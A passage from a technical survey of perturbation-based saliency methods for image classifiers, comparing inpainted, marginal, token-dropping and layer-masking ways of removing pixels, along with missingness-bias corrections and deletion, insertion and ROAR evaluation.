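Grey is also the wrong comparison for most users. A grey fill tests how the network responds to a grey shape, but someone who asks why it reported a beagle usually wants to know what it would have reported without the dog. Answering that requires a fill that shows what the camera might plausibly have recorded in the dog's place.

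## Can a generated fill replace the hand-chosen value?

A generative model trained on photographs can supply a fill of this kind. It takes the kept part of an image and produces content that would plausibly complete it. Several different contents are usually plausible, so the full proposal is to draw many of them, run the network on each completed image and average the responses. If the mask keeps the pixels x_K and deletes the pixels x_D, the response without the deleted pixels becomes a conditional expectation:

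E[f | x_K] = Σ p(x_D | x_K) · f(x_K, x_D)

The sum runs over every possible content of the hole, and p(x_D | x_K) is the probability of that content given the remaining pixels. Using this probability is called conditional replacement. Marginal replacement instead uses the overall probability p(x_D), which ignores the rest of the image. One way to do this is to copy the same region from other randomly chosen photographs.

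Conditional and marginal replacement can give different results even for the two-pixel feature h = x₁ − x₂, which is 0.4 for the image (0.9, 0.5). Suppose all brightnesses between 0 and 1 are equally common, but neighbouring pixels nearly always match. Marginal replacement of the second pixel leaves h at 0.4 on average, as random noise did, so the pixel looks irrelevant. Conditional replacement inserts a value close to 0.9, which lowers h to about zero and makes the pixel look responsible for the whole response.

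The user no longer has to choose a colour, but nobody knows p(x_D | x_K) for photographs, so every method uses a model of it. The saliency map depends on that model.

### Predicting a patch from its frame

A simple model uses only a patch's immediate surroundings. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, slid a patch of 10 by 10 pixels over a photograph. At each position they drew 10 replacements from a normal distribution, conditioned on the rest of a 14 by 14 square around the patch. The fill thus depended on a frame about two pixels wide. They averaged the class probability over the 10 completed images and compared it with the original:

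value = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the patch), where odds = p / (1 − p)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, which gives a value of about 3.2 (log₂ 9). Each pixel receives the average value of the patches that covered it.

Marginal replacement, used for comparison, took patches from the same place in other photographs. With GoogLeNet and photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the marginal maps gave high values to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. The evidence is example maps without scores, and the method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

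Under conditional replacement, a pixel scores highly only if the response depends on it and it cannot be predicted from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an improvement because a predictable pixel is redundant, but the same property also leads to the main objection to conditional fills.

The same procedure works for a unit inside the network if one measures the change in average activation instead of the change in odds. Averaging the maps of all units in a channel showed that one channel in the middle of GoogLeNet responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background.

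A mask that has to preserve a whole feature needs more than the right average activation, because the feature distance splits into two parts:

E‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖² = ‖E[F(x̃)] − F(x)‖² + E‖F(x̃) − E[F(x̃)]‖²

Here x̃ is the completed image and E is the average over draws. The second part measures how much the activations vary from draw to draw. Many arrangements of leaves could plausibly fill a hole in foliage, so this part may be large even if the average activations are right. The mask would then keep the foliage only because its details are unpredictable.

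### Searching for a mask with an inpainter

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, optimised a mask instead of sliding a patch, and filled the deleted region with an inpainter, a network trained to complete photographs with holes in them. An inpainter needs to know exactly which pixels are missing, so it cannot use a mask value of 0.3. Their method, FIDO, instead gives each pixel a probability θ that the mask keeps it. It draws keep-or-delete masks from these probabilities, completes each masked image and adjusts θ. The preservation version is:

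minimise over θ: E[−s_c(completed image) + λ Σ m(u)]

Here s_c is the log-odds of class c, and the sum is the number of kept pixels. (The published formulas have the area penalties of the deletion and preservation games swapped, since a value of 1 means a pixel is kept.) The final θ is the saliency map. The search takes about a minute per image.

Chang and colleagues ran this search with six fills on a ResNet classifier and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored the maps with Dabkowski and Gal's crop measure and with localisation error. Lower is better for both:

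| Fill | Crop measure | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder (a generative model) | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The inpainter gave the best crop score and the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues attribute this to masks that keep only small, informative regions. The crop score is more relevant here. Because the crop contains no fill, the kept regions must contain good evidence for the class.

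A smaller comparison on 1,000 photographs separates the effect of the fill from the effect of the search. With blur as the fill, replacing the 2017 search with FIDO improved the crop score from 1.097 to 0.763. Replacing the blur with the inpainter then improved it to −0.092, so most of the gain came from the inpainter. Some of that gain may come from smaller masks, because the mask can keep less of the photograph if the inpainter can rebuild part of the evidence, and smaller crops score better on this measure.

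Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found signs of such rebuilding with the same inpainter. They gave it the birds from 50 photographs and had it fill in the backgrounds. The filled backgrounds contained feathers and beaks copied from the birds. So when a preservation mask deletes part of a bird, the inpainter can put some of it back elsewhere in the image.

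They used the deletion game instead, in which the inpainter has to continue the background over the object, which is closer to the task it was trained for. Chang and colleagues had preferred the preservation game because the deletion game gave them more artifacts, so both versions have a known weakness.

### How much does the inpainter add?

Agarwal and Nguyen first tested how well different fills remove an object. They replaced the birds in 1,000 photographs and counted how often Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, still named the right species:

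| Fill in place of the bird | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainter | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

The inpainter removed more of the evidence than blur or grey, but noise removed the most. The blur result is a reason for caution about the many masks that use blur. In a separate check with 2,000 photographs, ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32 even when the entire image was blurred.

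They then added the inpainter to Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square, LIME and the 2017 optimised mask. LIME, a 2016 method, divides an image into segments, greys out random sets of them and fits a linear model to the resulting class probabilities. They redesigned the optimised mask because adding an inpainter to the original search had not improved the maps in early trials. Their version drops the area and smoothness penalties and the random shifts. It starts with the whole image and repeatedly deletes the two mask cells with the largest gradients until the class probability reaches chance.

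| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Redesigned mask | 24.4% | 24.03% |

The original 2017 mask had an error of 29.35% in the same test. The redesign accounts for almost 5 of the 5.3 points between the original mask and the inpainted version, and the inpainter for less than 0.4. The inpainter mattered more in a deletion test that replaced the highest-ranked pixels with grey, where the redesign improved the score from 0.165 to 0.153 and the inpainter improved it further to 0.131. This test used a different fill from the inpainted maps, so their advantage on it did not come from a match between method and test.

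Agarwal and Nguyen also show why realistic fills can help. The top label for about 20.5% of LIME's greyed images was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), while the labels of the inpainted images were spread almost evenly over the classes. When the sliding square lay outside the object's box, a grey fill changed the class probability by 0.09 on average and an inpainted fill by 0.04. Much of a grey square's effect therefore comes from the square itself.

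### A newer inpainter in LIME

The 2019 experiments used an inpainter called DeepFill. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) replaced it with a more recent one, LaMa, to make a version of LIME called LILI. The paper illustrates a failure of fixed fills with a photograph of a sticking plaster. LIME missed the plaster with eight different replacement colours, but LILI marked it as the most important segment.

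The realism test compared 10,000 photographs with five altered versions of each, using Fréchet inception distance. This distance is calculated from the average and variation of a classifier's activations on each set of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5 and LIME with DeepFill 56.5. By this measure, DeepFill, the older inpainter, produced less realistic images than ordinary LIME did with flat patches of colour. But because the altered images came from the same photographs as the reference set, an inpainter that restored every deleted object would score almost perfectly.

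In one photograph, LaMa redrew three deleted rose hips using a few edge pixels that the deleted segments had failed to cover. Lindl and colleagues therefore expand each deleted segment by a few pixels on every side. This hid the leftover edges, and LaMa then filled the area with background.

They tested the expansion on 100 photographs with the crop measure:

| Expansion | LILI | LIME with DeepFill |
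|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | −1.766 | −1.637 |
| 3 pixels | −1.816 | −1.699 |
| 5 pixels | −1.733 | −1.647 |
| 8 pixels | −1.692 | −1.744 |

Ordinary LIME scored −1.625. LILI did best when segments were expanded by 3 pixels, and expanding them by 8 gave a worse result than not expanding them. One likely reason is that expansion also deletes neighbouring content. For a square segment 30 pixels wide, 8 extra pixels on each side more than double the deleted area, but the map still assigns the whole effect to the original segment.

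The differences are small compared with the variation between photographs. LILI's best average is 0.19 better than LIME's, while the scores for the middle half of the photographs span more than 1 for either method. Lindl and colleagues report no significance test, so the results suggest an improvement but don't establish one.

LILI was also slightly less stable than LIME. Over ten runs per photograph, the agreement between rankings of the top ten segments (1 means identical rankings) was 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME with DeepFill. Agarwal and Nguyen had found inpainted LIME more stable than grey LIME, but they used other similarity measures and half as many altered images per explanation. Lindl and colleagues suggest that a segment's generated fill depends on which other segments are missing, so deleting the same segment can have different effects. LILI took about 12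 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME.

### Replacing seals with ice and boats

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a seal detector with a larger generative model, Stable Diffusion. They trained the object detector YOLOv9 to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They then took the 44 test images in which it found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, outlined the seals with a segmentation model, and used Stable Diffusion to edit the photographs in three ways.

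First, they replaced the seals with natural background such as ice or water. The detector then found nothing in 36 of the 44 images. Average confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108. (The paper gives 0.108 as the average for the other 8 images, but it must cover all 44, with missed seals counted as zero, because every remaining detection had a confidence of at least 0.40.)

Next, they tried to replace the seals with boats using the generator. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those. In the other 24 images, the generator removed the seal without adding a boat.

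Finally, they pasted the seals onto 15 generated backgrounds, including deserts, offices and cities. The detector failed to detect the seals in only 42 of 660 images (6.4%), although the rate was 31.8% for beaches.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals and hardly at all on the scene. The pasted seals are stronger evidence for this than the hidden ones, since almost any fill that hides a seal should stop a detector from finding it. The researchers did not repeat the edits with grey or blur, so the study does not show that photorealistic fills led to a different result. The boats are more informative because they reveal a specific confusion that the developers can correct with new training images.

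The boats also show that a result can reflect the generator as well as the detector. Two edits that looked alike could give different results, with no detection in one and a confidence of 0.45 in the other. If the detector reports a seal where the boat should be, it may be confusing boats with seals, or the generator may have drawn a boat with seal-like contours. Averaging over many fills would reduce random variation but not the generator's biases, and the study used a single fixed random seed. Its text prompt also specified natural background, so the fills were not drawn from everything that could plausibly occupy the hole, which on an ice floe could include another seal.

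Different inpainters fail on different kinds of images. LaMa did well in LILI, but Aghakishiyeva and colleagues found that its fills on the drone photographs were often unrealistic or incomplete. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and celebrities' faces, which may have included few or no aerial views of seals on ice.

### When one pixel predicts another

A perfect inpainter would remove these practical problems, but conditional replacement would still have a more basic one. Suppose a network's response is simply the value of pixel A, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and pixel B always equals A. For an image in which both are 1, deletion has these effects:

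| Deleted | Response with conditional fill | Response with marginal fill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When A is missing, the conditional fill reconstructs its value from B. The response doesn't change, so A scores zero although it is the only pixel the network uses. In the preservation game, keeping either pixel is enough to preserve the response, so the map may mark only B, which the network doesn't use. Marginal replacement gives the correct answer for both pixels.

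Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example against the theory behind SHAP, a popular explanation method from 2017. SHAP gives each input its Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. A and B each receive 0.25 with conditional replacement, while A receives 0.5 and B receives zero with marginal replacement. In theory, SHAP used conditional replacement, but its software used marginal replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is the right method.

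Their reason is causal. In the world, A and B may be correlated because both depend on something else, such as the lighting. Inside the computer, the inputs are separate causes of the output, and anyone can change one without changing the other. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one should therefore leave the others at their usual distribution:

E[Y | do(X_K = x_K)] = E[f(x_K, X_D)]

The "do" means someone sets the kept inputs to these values instead of observing them. The right-hand side is marginal replacement. An explanation of this kind is often called "true to the model."

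They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the true contribution of input j to be its weight times its distance from its average, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]). Marginal replacement came much closer to these values than conditional replacement. But marginal replacement computes exactly this formula for a linear model, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't show which definition is right.

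The opposing view, called true to the data, is that a network's behaviour matters only on inputs that can occur. Chang and colleagues argue that a classifier's response to unfamiliar input is ill-defined and that an explanation based on it is unsatisfactory. In the example, marginal replacement tests the network on images in which A and B differ, which never occur. A second network that returns A when the pixels match and 100 when they don't would behave exactly like the first on every real image. But deleting B with a marginal fill, which left the first network's response at 1, raises the second network's average response to 50.5. Deleting A has the same effect, so B looks as important as A because of behaviour that never occurs in practice. Conditional replacement gives the same results for both networks.

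A conditional fill shows which pixels carry evidence that the rest of the image lacks, which is useful for studying the objects in the photographs. Finding out which pixels the network uses requires changing A without changing B, and for that purpose Janzing and colleagues have the better argument.

Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If a mask deletes the snow, an inpainter will probably paint new snow because the husky is still in the image. If the mask deletes the dog, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow. The test then hides the classifier's reliance on snow, which is the fault a developer would want to find. Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should not depend on the image, although they leave open whether better conditional fills could become reliable.

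Marginal replacement could reveal the role of the snow, but for photographs it means pasting in a region from an unrelated picture. The pasted region has visible borders and may contain other objects, so the network again receives an image unlike those it was trained on.

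## Can pixels be removed without putting anything in their place?

If a network could skip the deleted region, nobody would have to choose a fill colour, paste in another photograph or rely on an inpainter. The argument for trying this is based on measurements of how badly ordinary blanks distort a network's predictions.

### Black patches that look like a maze

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked them out step by step, either in random order or by saliency. ResNet-50 soon responded to the blanks more than to the picture. It labelled a partly covered flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Jain and colleagues measured this missingness bias in three ways:

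- Class entropy, which is high when the predictions for many photographs spread evenly over the classes. It fell steeply as black patches spread, because the predictions piled up on a few classes such as "maze" and "carton".
- The share of photographs that kept their original label. It dropped quickly even when the least salient patches went first.
- The similarity in meaning between the new label and the old one, according to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the photograph black, most of ResNet-50's labels had little to do with the original.

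Lost evidence could explain a changed label, but it less easily explains an unrelated one, such as "crossword" for a flatworm with a quarter of it removed. Replacing the pixels with other colours or noise had similar effects. Blur caused less bias, but it also removed less information, since people could still roughly recognise a fully blurred photograph.

The bias also made explanations less reliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed barely more than random ones. They then blacked out the top patches from four rankings: LIME on the original ResNet-50, LIME on a second ResNet-50 with a different random start, LIME on a vision transformer, and a random ranking. Each set of removals changed the original ResNet-50's labels at about the same rate.

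A version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask that used black as the fill did no better than random in this test. This doesn't prove the mask was wrong, because the test also blacked out patches, and doing so may have changed the labels regardless of which patches were covered.

### Dropping tokens

A convolution cannot skip a pixel without in effect giving it a value, because leaving the pixel out of the filter's weighted sum is the same as setting it to zero.

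A vision transformer works on a set of patch tokens, and the set can have any size. Jain and colleagues turn every patch into a token, add the position embeddings, and then discard the tokens of the deleted patches before the first self-attention layer. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, block attention to those tokens instead. In self-attention, token i gives every token j a score s_ij and takes an average of all the tokens' values, with weights

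a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Setting the scores of deleted tokens to a large negative number makes their weights practically zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one.

With dropped tokens, the small transformer ViT-S kept a high class entropy and kept its original label on most photographs when large parts were missing. When a label changed, the new one was usually still related to the image. The LIME test now gave sensible results. The transformer's own map changed its labels fastest, the map from a second ViT-S with a different random start came next, and ResNet-50's map and the random ranking had little effect. Part of the improvement came from the network's design, because ViT-S with black patches already showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

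Applied work has since adopted token dropping. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) removes tokens one at a time until a prediction such as "polyp" fails. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that tokens can be discarded "without causing missingness bias". The way attention is calculated gives a reason to doubt this claim.

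Suppose a token averages three tokens' values, 10, 2 and 0, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 5.6. If the third token is dropped, the weights become 0.625 and 0.375, and the result is 7. Keeping the third token but changing its value from 0 to 7 also gives 7. Dropping a token therefore has the same effect on this step as replacing its value with the weighted average of the others. This implicit fill adapts to the image and nobody has to choose it, but it is still a particular value and can raise or lower a feature.

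The remaining tokens also reveal the shape of the removed region, because they keep their position embeddings. For example, removing a pair of sunglasses leaves a sunglasses-shaped gap in the positions, accurate to about 16 pixels. The effect is probably small, since a transformer trained without missing tokens cannot have learned a code like those Jethani and colleagues found, but Jain and colleagues did not test it separately.

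### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the nearest equivalent for convolutions and called it layer masking. Every layer receives a mask along with its input:

1. The method sets the deleted positions to zero, then gives those at the edge of the hole the average of their kept neighbours. It repeats this, moving inwards, until the border is as wide as the layer's filter.
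2. The layer runs as usual on the padded input.
3. A position in the output counts as kept if at least one position in its window was kept. Where the network adds two branches together, only positions kept in both survive.
4. The final pooling step averages over the kept positions alone.

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over all amounts of deletion from none to the whole image, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

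| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| Most salient first | 34.0% | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Least salient first | 58.2% | 62.1% | 70.3% |

When black or grey replaced the removed patches, removing patches at random did more damage than removing the most salient ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the scattered squares, which resemble a maze or crossword. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first did the most damage, as expected if the network were responding to what remained of the image.

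In a second comparison, averaged over several ways of dividing the image, grey reached 44.0%, layer masking with zeros at the edge of the hole reached 45.0%, and the full method reached 56.0%. Carrying the mask through the network therefore added about one point, and the neighbour averages added the other 11. Layer masking still uses a fill, but only in a narrow border that it recomputes at every layer. In the two-pixel example, a missing second pixel would take the first pixel's value, and h = x₁ − x₂ would fall to zero, much as it does with conditional replacement.

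An alternative, called partial convolution, is to scale up the sum when part of the window is missing, as attention does with its weights. For the two-pixel feature, this would double 0.9 to 1.8. On randomly removed patches, it reached only 19.2%, barely better than replacing them with black.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether a network can recognise a removed object from the outline of the hole. They cut objects out of correctly classified photographs and measured how often ResNet-50 still named them. Then they divided each mask into quarters and swapped these diagonally, which broke up the outline without changing the size of the deleted area. Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the broken one, so the outline evidently helped the network least with this method. When the holes were filled with black or grey, ResNet-50 still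 recognised many sunglasses and obelisks. Both shape and colour may have helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. The fill colour could also mislead the network, which often classified a prairie grouse cut out in black as a "black grouse".

This is good evidence that layer masking leaks less than filling the masked region with a flat colour. It does not support the claim in the paper's conclusion that the output focuses only on the unmasked input and not on the masking pattern, because the edge of the masked region still determines which neighbour averages enter the network.

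### Making blanks familiar

A network can also be trained on images with holes. Jain and colleagues retrained both designs with half the patches missing. ResNet-50 then kept its labels much longer as patches were removed, and its own LIME map outperformed the other three. The transformer behaved almost as before, so they concluded that transformers don't need retraining when the missing patches' tokens are dropped.

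Covert, Kim and Lee, by contrast, regard a partial set of tokens as unlike anything in ordinary training, and found that training with random masks was important for handling it properly. Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top label, while Covert, Kim and Lee compared all the class probabilities with those for the full image. The probabilities can change a lot without changing the top label, so the second measure is stricter and closer to what preserving a feature would require.

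For a network f that is already trained, Covert, Kim and Lee fine-tune a copy g, called a surrogate, to give the same probabilities from a random subset of patches x_S as f gives from the full image x:

minimise over g: E[ D_KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. They show that the best possible surrogate returns

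g(x_S) = E[ f(x) | x_S ]

This is the conditional expectation that inpainting methods try to estimate, so a surrogate performs conditional replacement without generating any pixels. Janzing and colleagues' objection therefore also applies to it. An ideal surrogate assigns credit to pixels that don't affect the original network's output if they help to predict pixels that do.

A surrogate is also a different network, and Jain and colleagues warn that conclusions from a retrained model may not hold for the original. This is a serious problem when trying to explain why a particular classifier made a particular mistake. Developers can avoid it by training the classifier with masks from the start and deploying that same classifier.

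Many training recipes already include pasting grey blanks over images to improve accuracy. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that grey did better than layer masking. When random patches were removed, average accuracy was 72.3% with grey and 60.5% with layer masking. EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, which had similar training, also did better with grey. But the ResNet-50 still seemed to use the outline of the removed region for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. Blanks placed at random carry no information about the class, so training on them doesn't teach a network to ignore an outline that does.

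### Correcting the scores afterwards

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a 2026 paper by Sridhar, Xue and Wong, leaves both the image and the network alone and corrects only the class scores. It measures bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked inputs, p′(c), with how often it does so on the originals, p(c):

bias = Σ_c p′(c) · log( p′(c) / p(c) )

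Suppose a network labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and the other half "healthy", but labels 80% of the masked copies "healthy". With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19.

The correction, MCal, takes the list of class scores z before conversion to probabilities and computes

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights and b a list of constants. Sridhar and colleagues fit both so that the corrected scores for a masked input predict the label that the network gave the original. With four classes this takes only 20 numbers, and in their timing runs the fit finished within five seconds. The objective is convex, meaning that it has no inferior local optimum in which the search could get stuck. Since the bias grows with the amount of masking, they fit a separate correction for each level, in steps of a sixteenth for images.

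They tested three kinds of medical data. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and breast tissue slides (BreakHis), with black patches as the fill. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered exam questions with some words replaced by a placeholder. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, worked on tables of measurements with average values as the fill. These are the bias scores, where lower is better:

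| Data | Uncorrected | Other fill | Retrained | Built-in skipping | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
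| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (table) | 0.106 | 0.0702 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

"Other fill" means the average colour for images, shorter text for language, and average values for tables. "Built-in skipping" means blocked attention for the transformer and the language model, and XGBoost's own handling of missing values.

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining had the lowest. Part of MCal's advantage comes from using a separate correction for each level of masking, while the retrained model handled all levels at once. Sridhar and colleagues found that a single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining.

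Blocked attention barely reduced the bias on X-rays and tissue slides and slightly increased it on brain scans, which is surprising given the results of Jain and colleagues. One possible reason is that the measure also counts justified changes in prediction. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but it still shifts the class frequencies. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the shift towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, unmasked.

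The measure can also miss a bad correction. In the brain-scan example, a correction that restored the 50–50 split would score zero even if it gave every scan the wrong label. The paper's other tests make this unlikely, since accuracy was comparable or better at all levels of masking. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the original prediction better after correction. A trial with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, shows only that the method can work from output scores alone. The correction changed which words in a medical question looked important, but no medical expert checked the result.

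Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output. Their evidence supports this for predicted classes in small sets of medical categories. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers, and they warn of overfitting in such cases. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, also treat the problem at the output, but they focus on unreliable confidence rather than the shift between classes.

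### Which remedies could serve a feature?

All these experiments measured classes or class probabilities, so the conclusions here about features are inferences from how the methods work. The clearest case is MCal, which acts after the last layer. It doesn't change the effect of the blanks on any intermediate activation, so a mask that has to preserve a feature would be the same with or without it.

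One could fit a similar correction to the feature itself. This would take about 590,000 weights and constants for a class token of 768 numbers, and about 629 million for the VGG-19 layer that Du and colleagues preserved. Even a well-fitted correction that predicts the original feature from the masked one would learn to infer the missing content, so the mask could delete pixels that the feature depends on. A surrogate trained to reproduce a layer would make the same kind of inference, and its layer would no longer belong to the original network.

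Token dropping is better suited to class tokens than to patch tokens. The class token is present whichever patches the mask deletes, so its new value can be used directly in the feature distance. A dropped patch token has no final value to compare with the original. Comparing only the kept tokens would give a perfect score to a mask that keeps no tokens, so the objective would also need to reward coverage.

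Removing tokens also requires a different way of searching for the mask because, as Jain and colleagues point out, an optimised mask needs values between 0 and 1, while a token is either present or absent. Sampling whole masks, as Chang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Another option would be to add log m_j to every attention score for token j. This multiplies the token's attention weight by m_j before the weights are rescaled, so the token fades out smoothly as m_j goes from 1 to 0. But the network would not have seen partly faded tokens in training, and they could bring back the artifacts that Fong and Vedaldi found with free masks.

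Dropping tokens partway through the network takes less compute, but it does not test the effect of removing pixels. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) keeps a random 10% of the patch tokens from a chosen layer onwards and repeats this 1,000 times. Starting at layer 6, the 1,000 repeats take about as much compute as 47 full runs, because the earlier layers run only once. By that layer, however, each token can contain information from the whole image, so the remaining tokens can still carry information from the dropped patches.

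Layer masking is the most natural candidate for a convolutional layer, since it already produces activations at every depth and tracks which positions count as kept. It would need a similar safeguard against empty masks. Its neighbour averages would also enter the feature directly, and an edge-detecting layer might respond to the unusually smooth border. A mask found this way should therefore produce a similar response with a different fill before anyone attributes that response to the kept pixels.

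## How can a saliency map be tested when the test also replaces pixels?

The usual test of a saliency map deletes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how quickly the class score falls. The test also has to replace the deleted pixels with other values, so it can favour maps made with the same kind of replacement, as Sturmfels and colleagues found with blur.

### The area under a curve

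*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised the deletion and insertion scores. Each is the area under a curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed or restored. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most important first, and a smaller area is better. Insertion restores them in the same order to a heavily blurred copy, and a larger area is better.

Suppose an image has four equal patches (the numbers are invented). As the patches disappear in the map's order, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the deletion score is

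¼ · (0.9/2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0/2) ≈ 0.24

If deleting the pixels in reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the score is about 0.69, so the map's order is much better. For insertion, if the output rises from 0.1 on the blurred copy to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is 0.725.

The same calculation for the two-pixel feature h = x₁ − x₂ and the image (0.9, 0.5) shows the circularity:

| Fill used by the test | Area, x₁ deleted first | Area, x₂ deleted first |
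|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Grey | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| White | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A map that ranks x₁ first scores best with black and grey fills, and one that ranks x₂ first scores best with white. These are also the pixels that the optimal soft mask keeps with each fill, so each mask scores best on the test that uses its own fill. Picard and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of methods on real photographs changed greatly with the fill.

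For the insertion score, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region on a plain background might look like a balloon. For the deletion score, they set pixels to zero, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings and "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". That aim is questionable for a test of explanations, because a fill that confuses the classifier lowers the score whether or not the deleted pixels mattered.

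RISE, introduced in the same paper as the deletion test, makes its maps by dimming random parts of the image to zero, and the deletion test also replaces pixels with zero. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, RISE had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.108 against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Using zero in both the method and the test may account for some of this lead. It can't account for all of RISE's success, because RISE also had the best (highest) insertion score, 0.727 against 0.694 for LIME, and the insertion test starts from a blurred image instead of a zeroed one.

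According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion score favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while the insertion score favours spread-out maps, which restore more secondary evidence early. A method can therefore improve one score and worsen the other just by changing how finely it divides the image.

### Retraining on damaged images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the accuracy loss in such tests comes from unfamiliar input. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for classification, which the original network could not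 use.

Their benchmark, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), therefore trains a new network for every test:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average.

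A good map should produce low accuracy. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 methods on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). For comparison, they included two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

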